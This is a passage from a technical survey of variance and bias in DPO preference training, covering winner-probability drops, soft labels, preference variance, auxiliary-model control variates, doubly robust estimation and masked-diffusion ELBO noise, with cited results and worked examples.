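### When the winner's probability falls

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what one small DPO step does to each answer. To first order, the changes in log-probability are

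$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_l\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big),$$

where $C$ is the step size times $\beta\sigma(-s)$. The gap between them grows by $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the winner's own probability falls whenever $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$.

The same inner product that shrinks the noise can therefore lower the winner's log-probability. Suppose the winner's gradient has length 1 and the loser's has length 2. If the gradients are at right angles, the squared length of their difference is 5 and the winner's log-probability rises by $C$. If their inner product is 1.5, the squared length drops to 2, but the winner's log-probability falls by $0.5C$ and the loser's by $2.5C$. In summarisation experiments with Mistral 7B, Yuan and colleagues found that DPO lowered the log-probabilities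 of both winners and losers.

Yuan and colleagues also examined where in the text this happens. In a simplified model where the two answers differ by one token in the middle, training leaves the probabilities of the earlier tokens unchanged, raises the probability of the winner's version of the edited token, and lowers the probabilities of the shared tokens after it. They tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The winner's probability rose when the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when identical words followed the label, and fell further when there were more of them. However, the measured inner products did not cross the threshold in those cases, which they attributed to the first-order approximation.

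Single-token answers are not always safe either. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on one prompt at a time with one-word answers. When they taught OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. Yuan and colleagues' guarantee assumes that only the model's last layer learns. In Razin and colleagues' theory, the hidden representation also moves in the direction that separates "No" from "Never", and this shift may make an unrelated or opposite word more likely.

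Razin and colleagues found that training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to prefer refusals reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. They had sampled two answers from the model for each of a set of unsafe prompts, and for more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were already refusals.

Razin and colleagues sorted pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, by similarity into groups of 512 and trained models on the groups. Edit distance, a measure of overlap in wording, did not predict where the winner's probability would fall, but a score based on the model's hidden representations ranked the groups perfectly. The score, $\langle h_w,h_l\rangle-\|h_w\|^2$, has the same form as the condition above, with summed hidden vectors in place of gradients. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering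 it.

The fall in the winner's probability is often harmless, because the probability may go to answers that are just as good. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single DPO step also raised the probability of paraphrases of the winner. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the fall, that preferences involving many qualities at once spread the policy's probability over more answers. Some developers prevent the fall by changing the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) scales down the loser's term, and the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Polish language model trained with a variant that penalises a fall in the winner's probability.

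### Minimally revised text pairs

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested whether closely matched pairs make better training data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote each losing answer, and GPT-4 Turbo revised it as lightly as possible to produce the winner. They compared these pairs with pairs of Llama samples ranked by a judge, and with pairs whose winner was a fresh answer from a stronger model. All three datasets used the same 32,000 prompts.

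The table gives the gain, in percentage points, at the best of 18 checkpoints on two editions of a benchmark of hard questions. APO-zero is the paper's alternative loss, which explicitly raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's.

| Source of the pairs | Token overlap | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light revision | 43% | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
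| Two samples, judged | 39% | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Fresh answer from stronger model | 24% | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

Light revision clearly beat a fresh answer from a stronger model, which suggests that uncontrolled differences between paired responses do harm. But with ordinary DPO, light revision did no better than judging two samples, and it did worse on the June questions. It did better only with the loss that keeps the winning response's probability from falling. The coupling was also weak, since the revised pairs shared only slightly more tokens than the judged ones. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not measure gradient variance, so we cannot tell from the scores how much of the benefit came from less noise.

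Won and colleagues point out that advice on choosing pairs conflicts, with some researchers seeking the largest quality gap and others the smallest difference. *DCRM* (2025) combines the two aims by selecting pairs with a large reward gap and a small distance between the answers. This fits the variance formula, because it helps to match the answers in everything except the quality being taught. If their quality matches too, the model has nothing to learn. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that DPO loses its signal when winners and losers come from nearly the same distribution, and finds that the winner's quality usually matters more than the choice of loser. A closer analogue of common random numbers exists for images, where the winner and loser receive the same added noise.

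### Soft labels

Soft labels reduce label noise more directly, by averaging a pair's gradient over both possible labels. If the labels are weighted by their true probabilities, $p$ and $1-p$, this averaging is a Rao–Blackwellisation and removes all the label variance.

In practice $p$ is unknown and the code has to use an estimate $\hat p$. The gradient becomes

$$-\beta\,(\hat p-\sigma(s))\,d,\qquad\text{with bias}\qquad-\beta\,(\hat p-p)\,d .$$

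For a single pair, even a rough estimate $\hat p$ of the preference probability $p$ gives a more accurate gradient than a sampled label. With $p=0.7$ and $\hat p=0.8$, the squared error is $0.01\,\beta^2\|d\|^2$ for the estimate and $0.21\,\beta^2\|d\|^2$ for a sampled label. But if the estimate makes the same error on many similar pairs, sampled labels give a more accurate average gradient once there are more than 21 pairs. Training with soft labels also pulls the policy towards $\sigma(s)=\hat p$, so in this example it would learn odds of 4 to 1 instead of the annotators' 7 to 3.

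Estimates can be much worse than that. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair where a reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one. Under Bradley–Terry this gives $\hat p=0.998$ for the wrong answer, so a soft label would be no better than a hard one. The policy favoured the correct answer by 5.5 points, so DPO would give the faulty pair almost its maximum weight. Using an auxiliary preference model as a control variate avoids inheriting such errors, because the estimator still uses the human label.

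Huang and colleagues note that a reward model often labels the pairs, and it always picks the answer it scores higher. Many datasets therefore have no random labeling noise to average away. If the reward model gives an answer a 70% chance of winning, the hard label sets that chance to 100%. Using 70% as a soft label corrects this bias, assuming the 70% is right, but removes no variance.

### Weight and direction

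The DPO gradient for a pair is, up to the factor $-\beta$, a weight $w=\sigma(-s)$ times a direction $d=g_w-g_l$. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, split the variance accordingly:

$$\operatorname{Var}(wd)\approx\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[w]^2\operatorname{Var}(d)}_{\text{direction}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2\operatorname{Var}(w)}_{\text{weight}}.$$

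The formula is approximate, even if $w$ and $d$ are independent, because it omits the product of the two variances. At the start of training every weight is one half, so the weight part is zero and all the noise comes from the direction. The weight part grows as the policy comes to rank some pairs more confidently than others.

Li and colleagues connect the direction part to difficult prompts and the weight part to pairs of similar quality. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and divided the pairs into nine groups. Prompt complexity was the spread in perplexity (how surprising another language model finds a text) among ten sampled answers, and distinguishability was the difference between the two answers' quality scores. They then measured the variance of the gradient's length, here in units of $10^{-4}$:

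| Prompt complexity | Low distinguishability | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.82 | 2.45 | 3.71 |
| Middle | 3.25 | 4.18 | 5.62 |
| High | 5.91 | 7.34 | 9.85 |

Variance increased about threefold from simple to complex prompts and about twofold across each row. But these figures do not measure the two parts separately. They also do not capture differences in direction, so gradients of equal length that point in different directions would have a measured variance of zero.

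The link between similar answers and noisy weights is also doubtful. Li and colleagues argue that the score for such pairs fluctuates near zero, so the weight swings between 0 and 1. But scores near zero give weights near 0.5; a score between −0.4 and 0.4, for example, gives a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The table doesn't resolve this, because its "high distinguishability" label could refer to either clear or similar pairs. Li and colleagues use the term for clear pairs but rank the clearest pairs lowest.

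The paper used the two measures to order training from easy pairs to hard ones. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the best fixed order scored 41.2%, compared with 35.2% for standard DPO. The order mattered, because the same staged training with pairs assigned to stages at random scored only 34.5%. Sorting keeps every pair and makes the pairs within a batch more alike, but each stage then follows the gradient of its own group instead of the whole dataset's.

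### Preference variance

A model's answers differ greatly in quality on some prompts and hardly at all on others. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) measure this difference with preference variance, the variance of $\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$ over two answers drawn independently from the policy. It ranges from 0 to 0.25. Their example of a low-variance prompt is "Are you an AI assistant?", and their high-variance example is "How to hack a computer?", which the model may refuse or answer.

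One theorem bounds the length of a prompt's DPO gradient by a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, where that variance is computed from the rewards implied by the policy itself. The proof is flawed because it treats the winner and loser as two unlabelled samples, so that every pair occurs equally often in either order. At the start of training, the implied rewards are all equal, so the preference variance is zero and the bound forces the gradient to be zero. The real gradient is not zero, because the labels show which answer won.

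The underlying idea survives if the annotators' own preference probability $p$ replaces the policy's. At the start of training, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big\|\beta\,\mathbb{E}[(p-\tfrac12)\,d]\big\|\le\beta\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(p)\;\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2}.$$

Guo and colleagues compute something close to this in practice, since they use a separate reward model to score five answers from the initial policy. Preference variance also determines the label noise. If $\|d\|$ is the same for all pairs, the average label variance is $\beta^2\|d\|^2$ times $\tfrac14-\operatorname{Var}(p)$, and the average squared signal per pair is $\beta^2\|d\|^2\operatorname{Var}(p)$. A prompt with a preference variance of 0.05 therefore has four times as much label noise as signal, while one with 0.20 has a quarter as much noise as signal.

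Guo and colleagues trained separate models on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, and a random half. The figures below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with reference answers.

| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
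| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The highest half won every time, but the standard errors are between 1 and 2 points, so only the Chatbot Arena differences are convincing. In another experiment, the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave an unadjusted win rate of 37.0%, compared with a peak of 36.5% for the full dataset. This is a tie, but it is useful to match the full dataset with a tenth of the prompts. Guo and colleagues describe the UltraFeedback labels as human, but Li and colleagues trace them to GPT-4's quality scores.

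Lower label noise cannot explain the results in the table, because the labels in those runs were not random. The reward model chose the best and worst of the generated answers as winner and loser. Selecting prompts changed the training distribution, giving the policy more prompts with large quality differences and none of the others. Reweighting cannot correct for prompts that are never used, but randomly keeping some low-variance prompts and giving them extra weight could restore the original target on average.

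The selection rule of Huang and colleagues has the same effect. It favours pairs with a large reward gap that the policy does not yet reflect, which roughly means pairs with a large mean gradient. Their mislabelled example scores 0.7, below the average of 1.3, because the policy already strongly favours one of the two responses. This protects training from some faulty labels, but it also passes over pairs where the policy strongly favours the wrong response.

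### SVRG

Stochastic variance-reduced gradient (SVRG) is an optimiser that reduces data noise without discarding anything. It stores a snapshot $\tilde\theta$ of the parameters and computes the gradient there over the whole dataset, $\bar g(\tilde\theta)$. For each sampled pair $i$, it then uses

$$g_i(\theta)-g_i(\tilde\theta)+\bar g(\tilde\theta).$$

The pair's gradient at the snapshot is a control variate with a known mean. While the parameters stay close to the snapshot, the first two terms nearly cancel, leaving little noise.

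*Stochastic Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2017) applied SVRG to reinforcement learning, but *Policy Optimization with Stochastic Mirror Descent* (2019) observes that SVRG has rarely been chosen for reinforcement learning, despite its success in supervised learning. DPO looks like a better fit because its dataset is fixed, but there appears to be no published attempt to use SVRG for it.

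The extra computation is a likely reason. A snapshot needs a full pass over the data, and every later step needs two gradients per pair, so one epoch of SVRG takes about as much computation as three ordinary epochs. Guo and colleagues trained for only two epochs, and Li and colleagues for about three. SVRG also treats the recorded labels as correct, so it would follow the gradient of wrong labels more precisely too. When Li and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in UltraFeedback, standard DPO's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 8.15 to 7.68.

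## A second preference model as a control variate for human labels

Soft labels pass a preference model's mistakes on to the policy. A control variate can use the same model without this bias, because the loss subtracts the model's estimates on some pairs and adds them back on others. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) develops a method of this kind, also named VRPO. It has little else in common with masked-diffusion VRPO, so the name auxiliary-model VRPO is clearer.

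### The three-term loss

The method starts by training an auxiliary preference model on the human comparisons. This model takes two answers and outputs the probability that people prefer one to the other. It doesn't have to generate text, so it can be more flexible than DPO, which derives every preference from one reward per answer. For example, it can represent people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible with one reward per answer.

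The policy, here also called the primary model, then trains on a modified loss. Let $\ell_\theta(y_1,y_2,z)$ be the DPO loss for a pair, with $z=1$ if the annotator picked $y_1$ and $z=0$ otherwise. Let $q$ be the auxiliary model's probability that $y_1$ wins. The loss that the auxiliary model predicts for the pair is

$$m_\theta(y_1,y_2)=q\,\ell_\theta(y_1,y_2,1)+(1-q)\,\ell_\theta(y_1,y_2,0).$$

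For each labelled pair, the new loss is

$$\ell_\theta(y_1,y_2,z)\;-\;m_\theta(y_1,y_2)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1',y_2'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[m_\theta(y_1',y_2')\big].$$

The last term averages the predicted loss over fresh pairs of answers that the reference model generates for the same prompt. If the reference model also generated the labelled answers, both kinds of pair have the same distribution, so the last two terms cancel on average, however inaccurate the auxiliary model is. The control variate is $m_\theta(y_1,y_2)$, with a coefficient of 1, and the fresh pairs provide its mean without further human labels.

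Statisticians call this construction prediction-powered inference, which combines a few true labels with many model predictions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes it as a control variate for estimating a mean.

### A worked example

Suppose every prompt produces factual pairs and casual pairs equally often. In factual pairs, 90% of annotators prefer the longer answer, and in casual pairs, 50% do. The primary model has one parameter, the probability that the longer answer is preferred, so it makes the same prediction for both kinds of pair. With unlimited data, that parameter would converge to 70%.

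Suppose 60 of 100 labelled pairs happen to be factual, and the longer answer wins in 75 of the 100. Ordinary training fits 75%. An accurate auxiliary model predicts 74% for these pairs and 70% for fresh ones, so the three-term loss fits 75 − 74 + 70 = 71%. The correction removes the four points of error that came from having too many factual pairs. The remaining point comes from randomness in the annotators' choices, which the method cannot remove.

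An auxiliary model with its preferences reversed would predict 26% and 30%, giving a fit of 79%. Over many datasets the fits would still average 70%, but would be noisier. The variance per labelled pair is 0.21 with ordinary training, 0.17 with the accurate auxiliary model and 0.33 with the reversed one. *PPI++* (2023) tunes the coefficient on the two extra terms so that poor predictions get little weight. Auxiliary-model VRPO keeps the coefficient at 1.

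The figure of 0.17 also assumes an exact average over fresh pairs. Ye and colleagues approximated this average in their experiments by sampling one pair per prompt. If the same fresh pair is used throughout training, its own randomness adds 0.04 and brings the total back to 0.21. In general, a single independent fresh pair adds exactly as much variance as a perfect auxiliary model removes. Halving the coefficient would give 0.19, and drawing more fresh pairs would also recover some of the gain.

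### When the gain vanishes

Ye and colleagues prove that, with $n$ labelled pairs and a known reference model, their method lowers the variance of the learned parameters by

$$\frac{1}{n}A^{-1}HA^{-1}$$

plus two error terms. Here $A$ is the curvature of the loss at the best fit. $H$ measures how much the gradient, averaged over the possible labels, differs between answer pairs for the same prompt.

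For DPO, that label-averaged gradient is $-\beta\,(p-\sigma(s))\,d$, where $p$ is the share of annotators who prefer the first answer. If the primary model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the annotators' preferences exactly, then $p=\sigma(s)$ for every pair at the best fit. Each pair's gradient is then zero, so $H$ and the gain are zero too. If the model is misspecified, the gradients cancel only on average across pairs, so a chance surplus of one kind of pair shifts the fit. In the example, a model that could tell factual from casual pairs would fit 90% and 50% separately, and ten extra factual pairs would bias neither estimate.

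The model can be misspecified because people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, or because the policy cannot represent the reward behind them. A second theorem shows that the lower variance leads to a smaller expected loss of reward, and this gain also disappears when the model is correctly specified.

The condition is older than language models. Azriel, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-Supervised linear regression*, observed that extra unlabelled data typically don't help when a linear model is exactly right. *Efficient and Adaptive Linear Regression in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2017) explains that a correct model has the same best fit for any distribution of inputs. *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) extends the result well beyond linear regression. In linear regression, unlabelled data help more as the model gets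 worse, but *Semi-supervised linear regression* (2023) points out that a richer model may then be the better choice. That advice is hard to follow here because the policy has to write answers, which the richer model can only judge.

The theorem is also far from practical conditions. One of its error terms shrinks no faster than the gain unless the auxiliary model becomes accurate as the data grow. The other is small only if the labelled pairs greatly outnumber the parameters, and they do not for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

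### Parameter variance and gradient noise

The variance in this theorem is parameter variance, the spread of the finished models we would get if we collected the whole dataset many times, with new answers and new annotators, and trained to the end on each version. It is different from gradient noise, which is the error in a single training step.

Reducing gradient noise need not reduce the variance of the final estimate, or vice versa. In the example, ordinary training with exact gradients on the 100 labelled pairs would still end at 75%, so SVRG could remove nearly all the gradient noise without changing the five-point error. Auxiliary-model VRPO moves the end point to 71%, but the fresh pairs may make individual steps noisier. The two kinds of variance are less distinct when training makes only one pass through the data, because each batch is then a new sample from the population and its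 noise affects the final parameters. Ye and colleagues evaluated their models by rewards and win rates, which don't show how much of either kind of variance the method removed.

### Results on dialogue data

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of human comparisons between chatbot replies. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of the trained models' answers, presented in random order. The table gives the share of comparisons that auxiliary-model VRPO won, across five sampling temperatures.

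| Opponent | Comparisons won by auxiliary-model VRPO |
|---|---|
| Dr. DPO (built for noisy labels) | 53–64% |
| rDPO (built for noisy labels) | 59–72% |
| cDPO (built for noisy labels) | 68–81% |
| IPO (squared loss) | 75–81% |
| DPO | 78–81% |
| DPO-hinge (hinge loss) | 81–84% |
| CPO (no reference model) | 85–95% |
| ORPO (supervised training with a preference penalty) | 94–98% |

This is the source of the paper's headline claim of 53–98% over nine baselines. The ninth baseline is the supervised model that training started from. The comparison with DPO-hinge is the most informative, because auxiliary-model VRPO used the same hinge loss and differed in the two added terms.

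The dialogue baselines were not strong. They ran at default settings with no search over $\beta$, except that Dr. DPO and rDPO used the label-error rate reported as best for this dataset in their original papers. In a separate experiment on film reviews, DPO at $\beta=0.1$ hardly moved away from the reference model, so Ye and colleagues also tried smaller values. Auxiliary-model VRPO still generally achieved higher reward at the same KL divergence.

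The judge is also a problem, because the researchers asked it only which response was "more helpful", although the dataset also covers harmlessness. For a summarisation test, they noticed that GPT-4o-mini favoured extra detail and told it to prefer shorter summaries, but they did not correct for this in the dialogue instructions. In one published example, auxiliary-model VRPO's answer wrongly says that Meta is the Greek word for "metamorphosis", and the judge praised the added context. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with the supervised model's answers as the reference, the method won 93.8% of comparisons and Dr. DPO won 90.9%. Adjusting for length narrowed the gap to 93.0% against 92.2%.

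Ye and colleagues also used the three-term loss to train reward models for RLHF. The resulting policies won 48–64% of comparisons against ordinary RLHF with the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and 52–77% with GRPO. These gains are smaller than those over DPO. Because each prompt had only one fresh pair, it is unclear how much of any of these improvements came from lower variance. The extra terms also expose the policy to new answers, which could help by itself.

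### Doubly robust preference optimisation

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) applies a similar correction to a different objective, the probability that an answer from the policy beats one from the reference model. This objective requires no reward, so it does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model.

One way to estimate it is to sample new answers from the policy and ask a preference model $\hat g$ how often they would win. This fails if $\hat g$ is wrong. Another is to reweight the human labels by $w(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so that answers the policy favours count for more. This fails if $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is not the model that wrote the data. The doubly robust estimator combines them:

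$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat g(y,y_a)\big]+\frac12\big(w(y_1)-w(y_2)\big)\big(z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big).$$

The estimator is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as data accumulate, if either $\hat g$ or the weights are right. If $\hat g$ is right, $z-\hat g$ averages to zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the second part of the estimator cancels the bias of the first. The bias depends on the product of the errors in $\hat g$ and the weights, so halving both errors cuts the bound on the bias to a quarter.

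Auxiliary-model VRPO has a weaker form of this property. If its auxiliary model is right but its reference model is wrong, the first two terms of the loss cancel on average, and the remaining term trains the policy on fresh pairs with correct preference probabilities. The best fit on those pairs is the same as on the original pairs if the policy is correctly specified, but may differ if it is misspecified.

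Xu and colleagues tested their estimator on film reviews, where they could compute the true win rate by simulation. The wrong preference model output random numbers, and the wrong reference model was the base model before fine-tuning. The table shows the mean squared error with a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Models supplied | 500 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.0022 | 0.0004 |
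| Preference model wrong | 0.0249 | 0.0166 |
| Reference model wrong | 0.0669 | 0.0084 |
| Both wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0460 |

Having one correct model helps a great deal. But when the preference model was wrong, the error hardly fell between 2,000 and 3,000 pairs, although a consistent estimator's error should keep falling. The likely cause is that the code caps very large weights, which reduces variance but adds bias. During policy training, the code limits weights much more tightly, to between 0.04 and 2.5, so double robustness holds only approximately.

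The trained policies gave mixed results. On summarisation, the method won 57.5–98.5% of comparisons against seven DPO variants. On dialogue, the version with a Bradley–Terry preference model performed about as well as DPO. A version with a more general preference model had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, below Dr. DPO's 92.2%.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, replace the fresh pairs with a large dataset labelled by an AI judge, and compute the correction from a smaller set with both human and AI labels. To test this, they flipped 40% of the labels at random and restored the true ones on a fifth of the pairs. On film reviews, with GPT-4o-mini in place of human annotators, ordinary DPO beat the supervised model 83.9% of the time, the corrected version 93.3%, and DPO with entirely true labels 96.1%. Random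 flips are a mild error, because an answer that 90% of annotators prefer still wins 58% of comparisons after the flips. A judge biased towards long answers could reverse the preference. *DeDPO* (2026) uses a similar correction for image generators.

### The best fit and the true preferences

A misspecified model still has a target, which is the set of parameters it would reach with unlimited data. In the example with factual and casual pairs, the target is 70%, which is wrong for both kinds. Lower variance brings the trained policy closer to this target but does not correct the mismatch between the target and what people prefer.

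Ye and colleagues split the policy's expected shortfall in reward into the shortfall at the target and a part that grows with parameter variance. Their method reduces only the second part. The proof also assumes that the best fit to the comparisons is the policy with the highest expected reward among those the model can represent, which they acknowledge is restrictive. Without that assumption, they can compare only upper bounds on the shortfall, because a better policy may lie near the target and random error may happen to produce it.

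Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a case in which DPO's target policy is worse than its starting policy. Three answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The policy starts at $\theta=0$ and can make the first answer more likely only by making the second, which is the best, less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, annotators prefer the first 73% of the time in those comparisons, so DPO raises $\theta$ and the best answer loses probability. With $\beta=1$, the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.85, even with unlimited data. Chance variation in the labels would prevent this mistake about one time in ten with only ten such comparisons, and almost never with a thousand.

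The reversal depends on some kinds of comparison being more common than others in the data. If the reference model wrote both answers in every pair, as auxiliary-model VRPO assumes, the three kinds would be equally common, and DPO would raise the average reward to about 1.17. But its best fit would still rank the worst answer above the middle one, giving the worst answer a 60% chance of winning that comparison when annotators give it 27%. Reducing the variance cannot fix this ranking, because no value of $\theta$ ranks all three answers correctly.

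Fixing misspecification requires a different model or a different loss. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) drops the assumption that a sigmoid links rewards to choices, which removes one source of misspecification. Gopalan and colleagues add an adjustable term for each answer to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. Training on UltraFeedback with their method raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam questions, from 25.4% to 39.3%, while training with DPO raised it to 27.1%.

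## Masked-diffusion language models: noise inside the preference score

With an ordinary language model, DPO computes each pair's preference score exactly. Masked-diffusion language models can't feasibly compute the exact probability of a text, so training code has to estimate the score from random samples. The noise in this estimate passes through the sigmoid, which causes bias as well as variance. Common random numbers remove nearly all the noise in the score without extra computation, but the trained models improve much less than the score does.

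### The ELBO as an average over masks

A masked-diffusion model starts from a row of mask tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order rather than from left to right. The training code hides each token of a finished text with probability $t$, and the model learns to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. The masking rate $t$, which most papers call the timestep, runs from 0 (nothing hidden) to 1 (everything hidden).

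The exact probability of an answer would require a sum over all the ways in which the model could have filled it in. The ELBO replaces that sum with an average:

$$B_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t}\Big[\frac1t\sum_{i\text{ hidden}}\log p_\theta(y^i\mid y_t,x)\Big]\;\le\;\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $t$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $y_t$ is a randomly masked copy of $y$. Dividing by $t$ makes up for the tokens that stay visible. In practice, Zhu and colleagues draw the number of hidden tokens $\ell$ uniformly from 1 to the text length $L$ and use $L/\ell$ in place of $1/t$. The average stays the same, but the variance is lower because the number of hidden tokens no longer fluctuates around its expected value.

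For example, suppose a model answers a question with "New York" or "Los Angeles", each half the time, and treat each word as one token. If the code hides one word of "New York", the model can infer it with certainty from the other, and the estimate is 0. If it hides both, each word has a probability of 0.5, and the estimate is $2\log 0.5\approx-1.39$. The two cases average to $\log 0.5\approx-0.69$, the answer's true log-probability, but any single draw is wrong by 0.69. Answers with hundreds of tokens can produce much larger errors.

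For most texts, the ELBO also lies below the true log-probability, and more draws don't close this gap. Zhu and colleagues argue that the gap can be small for well-trained models and that the symmetric form of DPO helps offset it. It could still matter for the losing answer, because training may push the lower bound down without making the answer less likely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes SPG, a reinforcement-learning method that adds an upper bound on the log-probability to deal with this problem for outputs with negative rewards.

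### Bias from noise inside the sigmoid

DPO needs four ELBOs per pair, one from the policy and one from the reference model for each answer. With estimates $\hat B$ in their place, the preference score becomes

$$\hat s=\beta\big[(\hat B_\theta(y_w)-\hat B_{\text{ref}}(y_w))-(\hat B_\theta(y_l)-\hat B_{\text{ref}}(y_l))\big].$$

This estimate is unbiased for the score $s$ that exact ELBOs would give, but its noise biases the loss $-\log\sigma(\hat s)$ upwards because the loss is convex in $\hat s$.

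Zhu and colleagues' training curves show how large this effect can be. At the start of training, every pair has an exact DPO loss of $\log 2\approx0.69$. When the policy and the reference model used the same draws, the plotted losses stayed between about 0.4 and 1.0. With separate draws, the plot's loss axis runs from 10 to 70. The less noisy curves fall faster and end lower, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign of better optimisation. But some of the difference is only bias in the loss, because a noisier estimate gives a higher average loss for the same policy.

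The noise also distorts the weight $\sigma(-\hat s)$ that DPO gives each pair. A pair with a true score of 2, which the policy ranks correctly, should have a weight of 0.12. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 raises the average weight to about 0.32. For a pair with a true score of −2, which the policy ranks wrongly, the same noise lowers the average weight from 0.88 to about 0.68. The wrongly ranked pair should count more than seven times as much as the correctly ranked one, but the noise reduces this to about twice as much.

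The table extends the calculation to three score variances that Zhu and colleagues measured. It assumes Gaussian noise, which is a simplification.

| Variance of the estimated score | Average weight at true score 2 | Average weight at true score −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2.2 (four shared draws) | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 16 (the example above) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 44.0 (one shared draw) | 0.39 | 0.61 |
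| 2183.7 (four separate draws) | 0.48 | 0.52 |

With separate draws, DPO loses almost all ability to tell settled pairs from unsettled ones.

These averages describe the weight alone. The gradient multiplies the weight by a direction, $\nabla_\theta\hat B_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\hat B_\theta(y_l)$, and the policy's masks affect both. If masks that produce a high score also tend to produce a long gradient vector, the average gradient differs from the average weight times the average direction, and the bias in the gradient may be larger or smaller than the table suggests. Drawing separate masks for the weight and the direction would remove this correlation but require extra computation.

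### Masked-diffusion VRPO

Zhu and colleagues begin by bounding the error in the loss for a single pair. Writing $\hat\ell$ for the estimated loss and $\ell$ for the loss at the true score, they prove

$$\mathbb{E}|\hat\ell-\ell|\le\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}\hat s},\qquad \operatorname{Var}\hat\ell\le4\operatorname{Var}\hat s.$$

Both bounds hold because the slope of $\log\sigma$ never exceeds 1. The paper calls the first quantity the bias, but it is the average absolute error, which includes noise that would cancel over many draws. The bias itself is at most $\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)/8$, because the second derivative of $\log\sigma$ never exceeds ¼ in size. Cutting the variance to a quarter therefore cuts the bound on the bias to a quarter, but only halves the bound on the absolute error.

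For the gradient there are two sources of error, noise in the weight and noise in the direction. If $C$ is the greatest possible length of $\nabla_\theta\hat s$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\nabla_\theta\hat\ell)\le\frac{C^2}{8}\operatorname{Var}\hat s+2\operatorname{Var}(\nabla_\theta\hat s).$$

(The published version has no factor of 2, because the proof drops some cross terms.) Sharing draws with the reference model shrinks only the first term.

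One of the three techniques that masked-diffusion VRPO combines is to use more draws per ELBO. The default is eight, which divides the variance of each ELBO estimate by eight compared with a single draw. Training took about 405 hours of H100 GPU time, which Zhu and colleagues put at less than 0.5% of the compute used for pre-training.

Another device is to spread the draws over as many timesteps as possible. With $n_t$ timesteps and $n_m$ masks at each, the law of total variance gives

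$$\operatorname{Var}\hat B=\frac{V_t}{n_t}+\frac{V_m}{n_t n_m},$$

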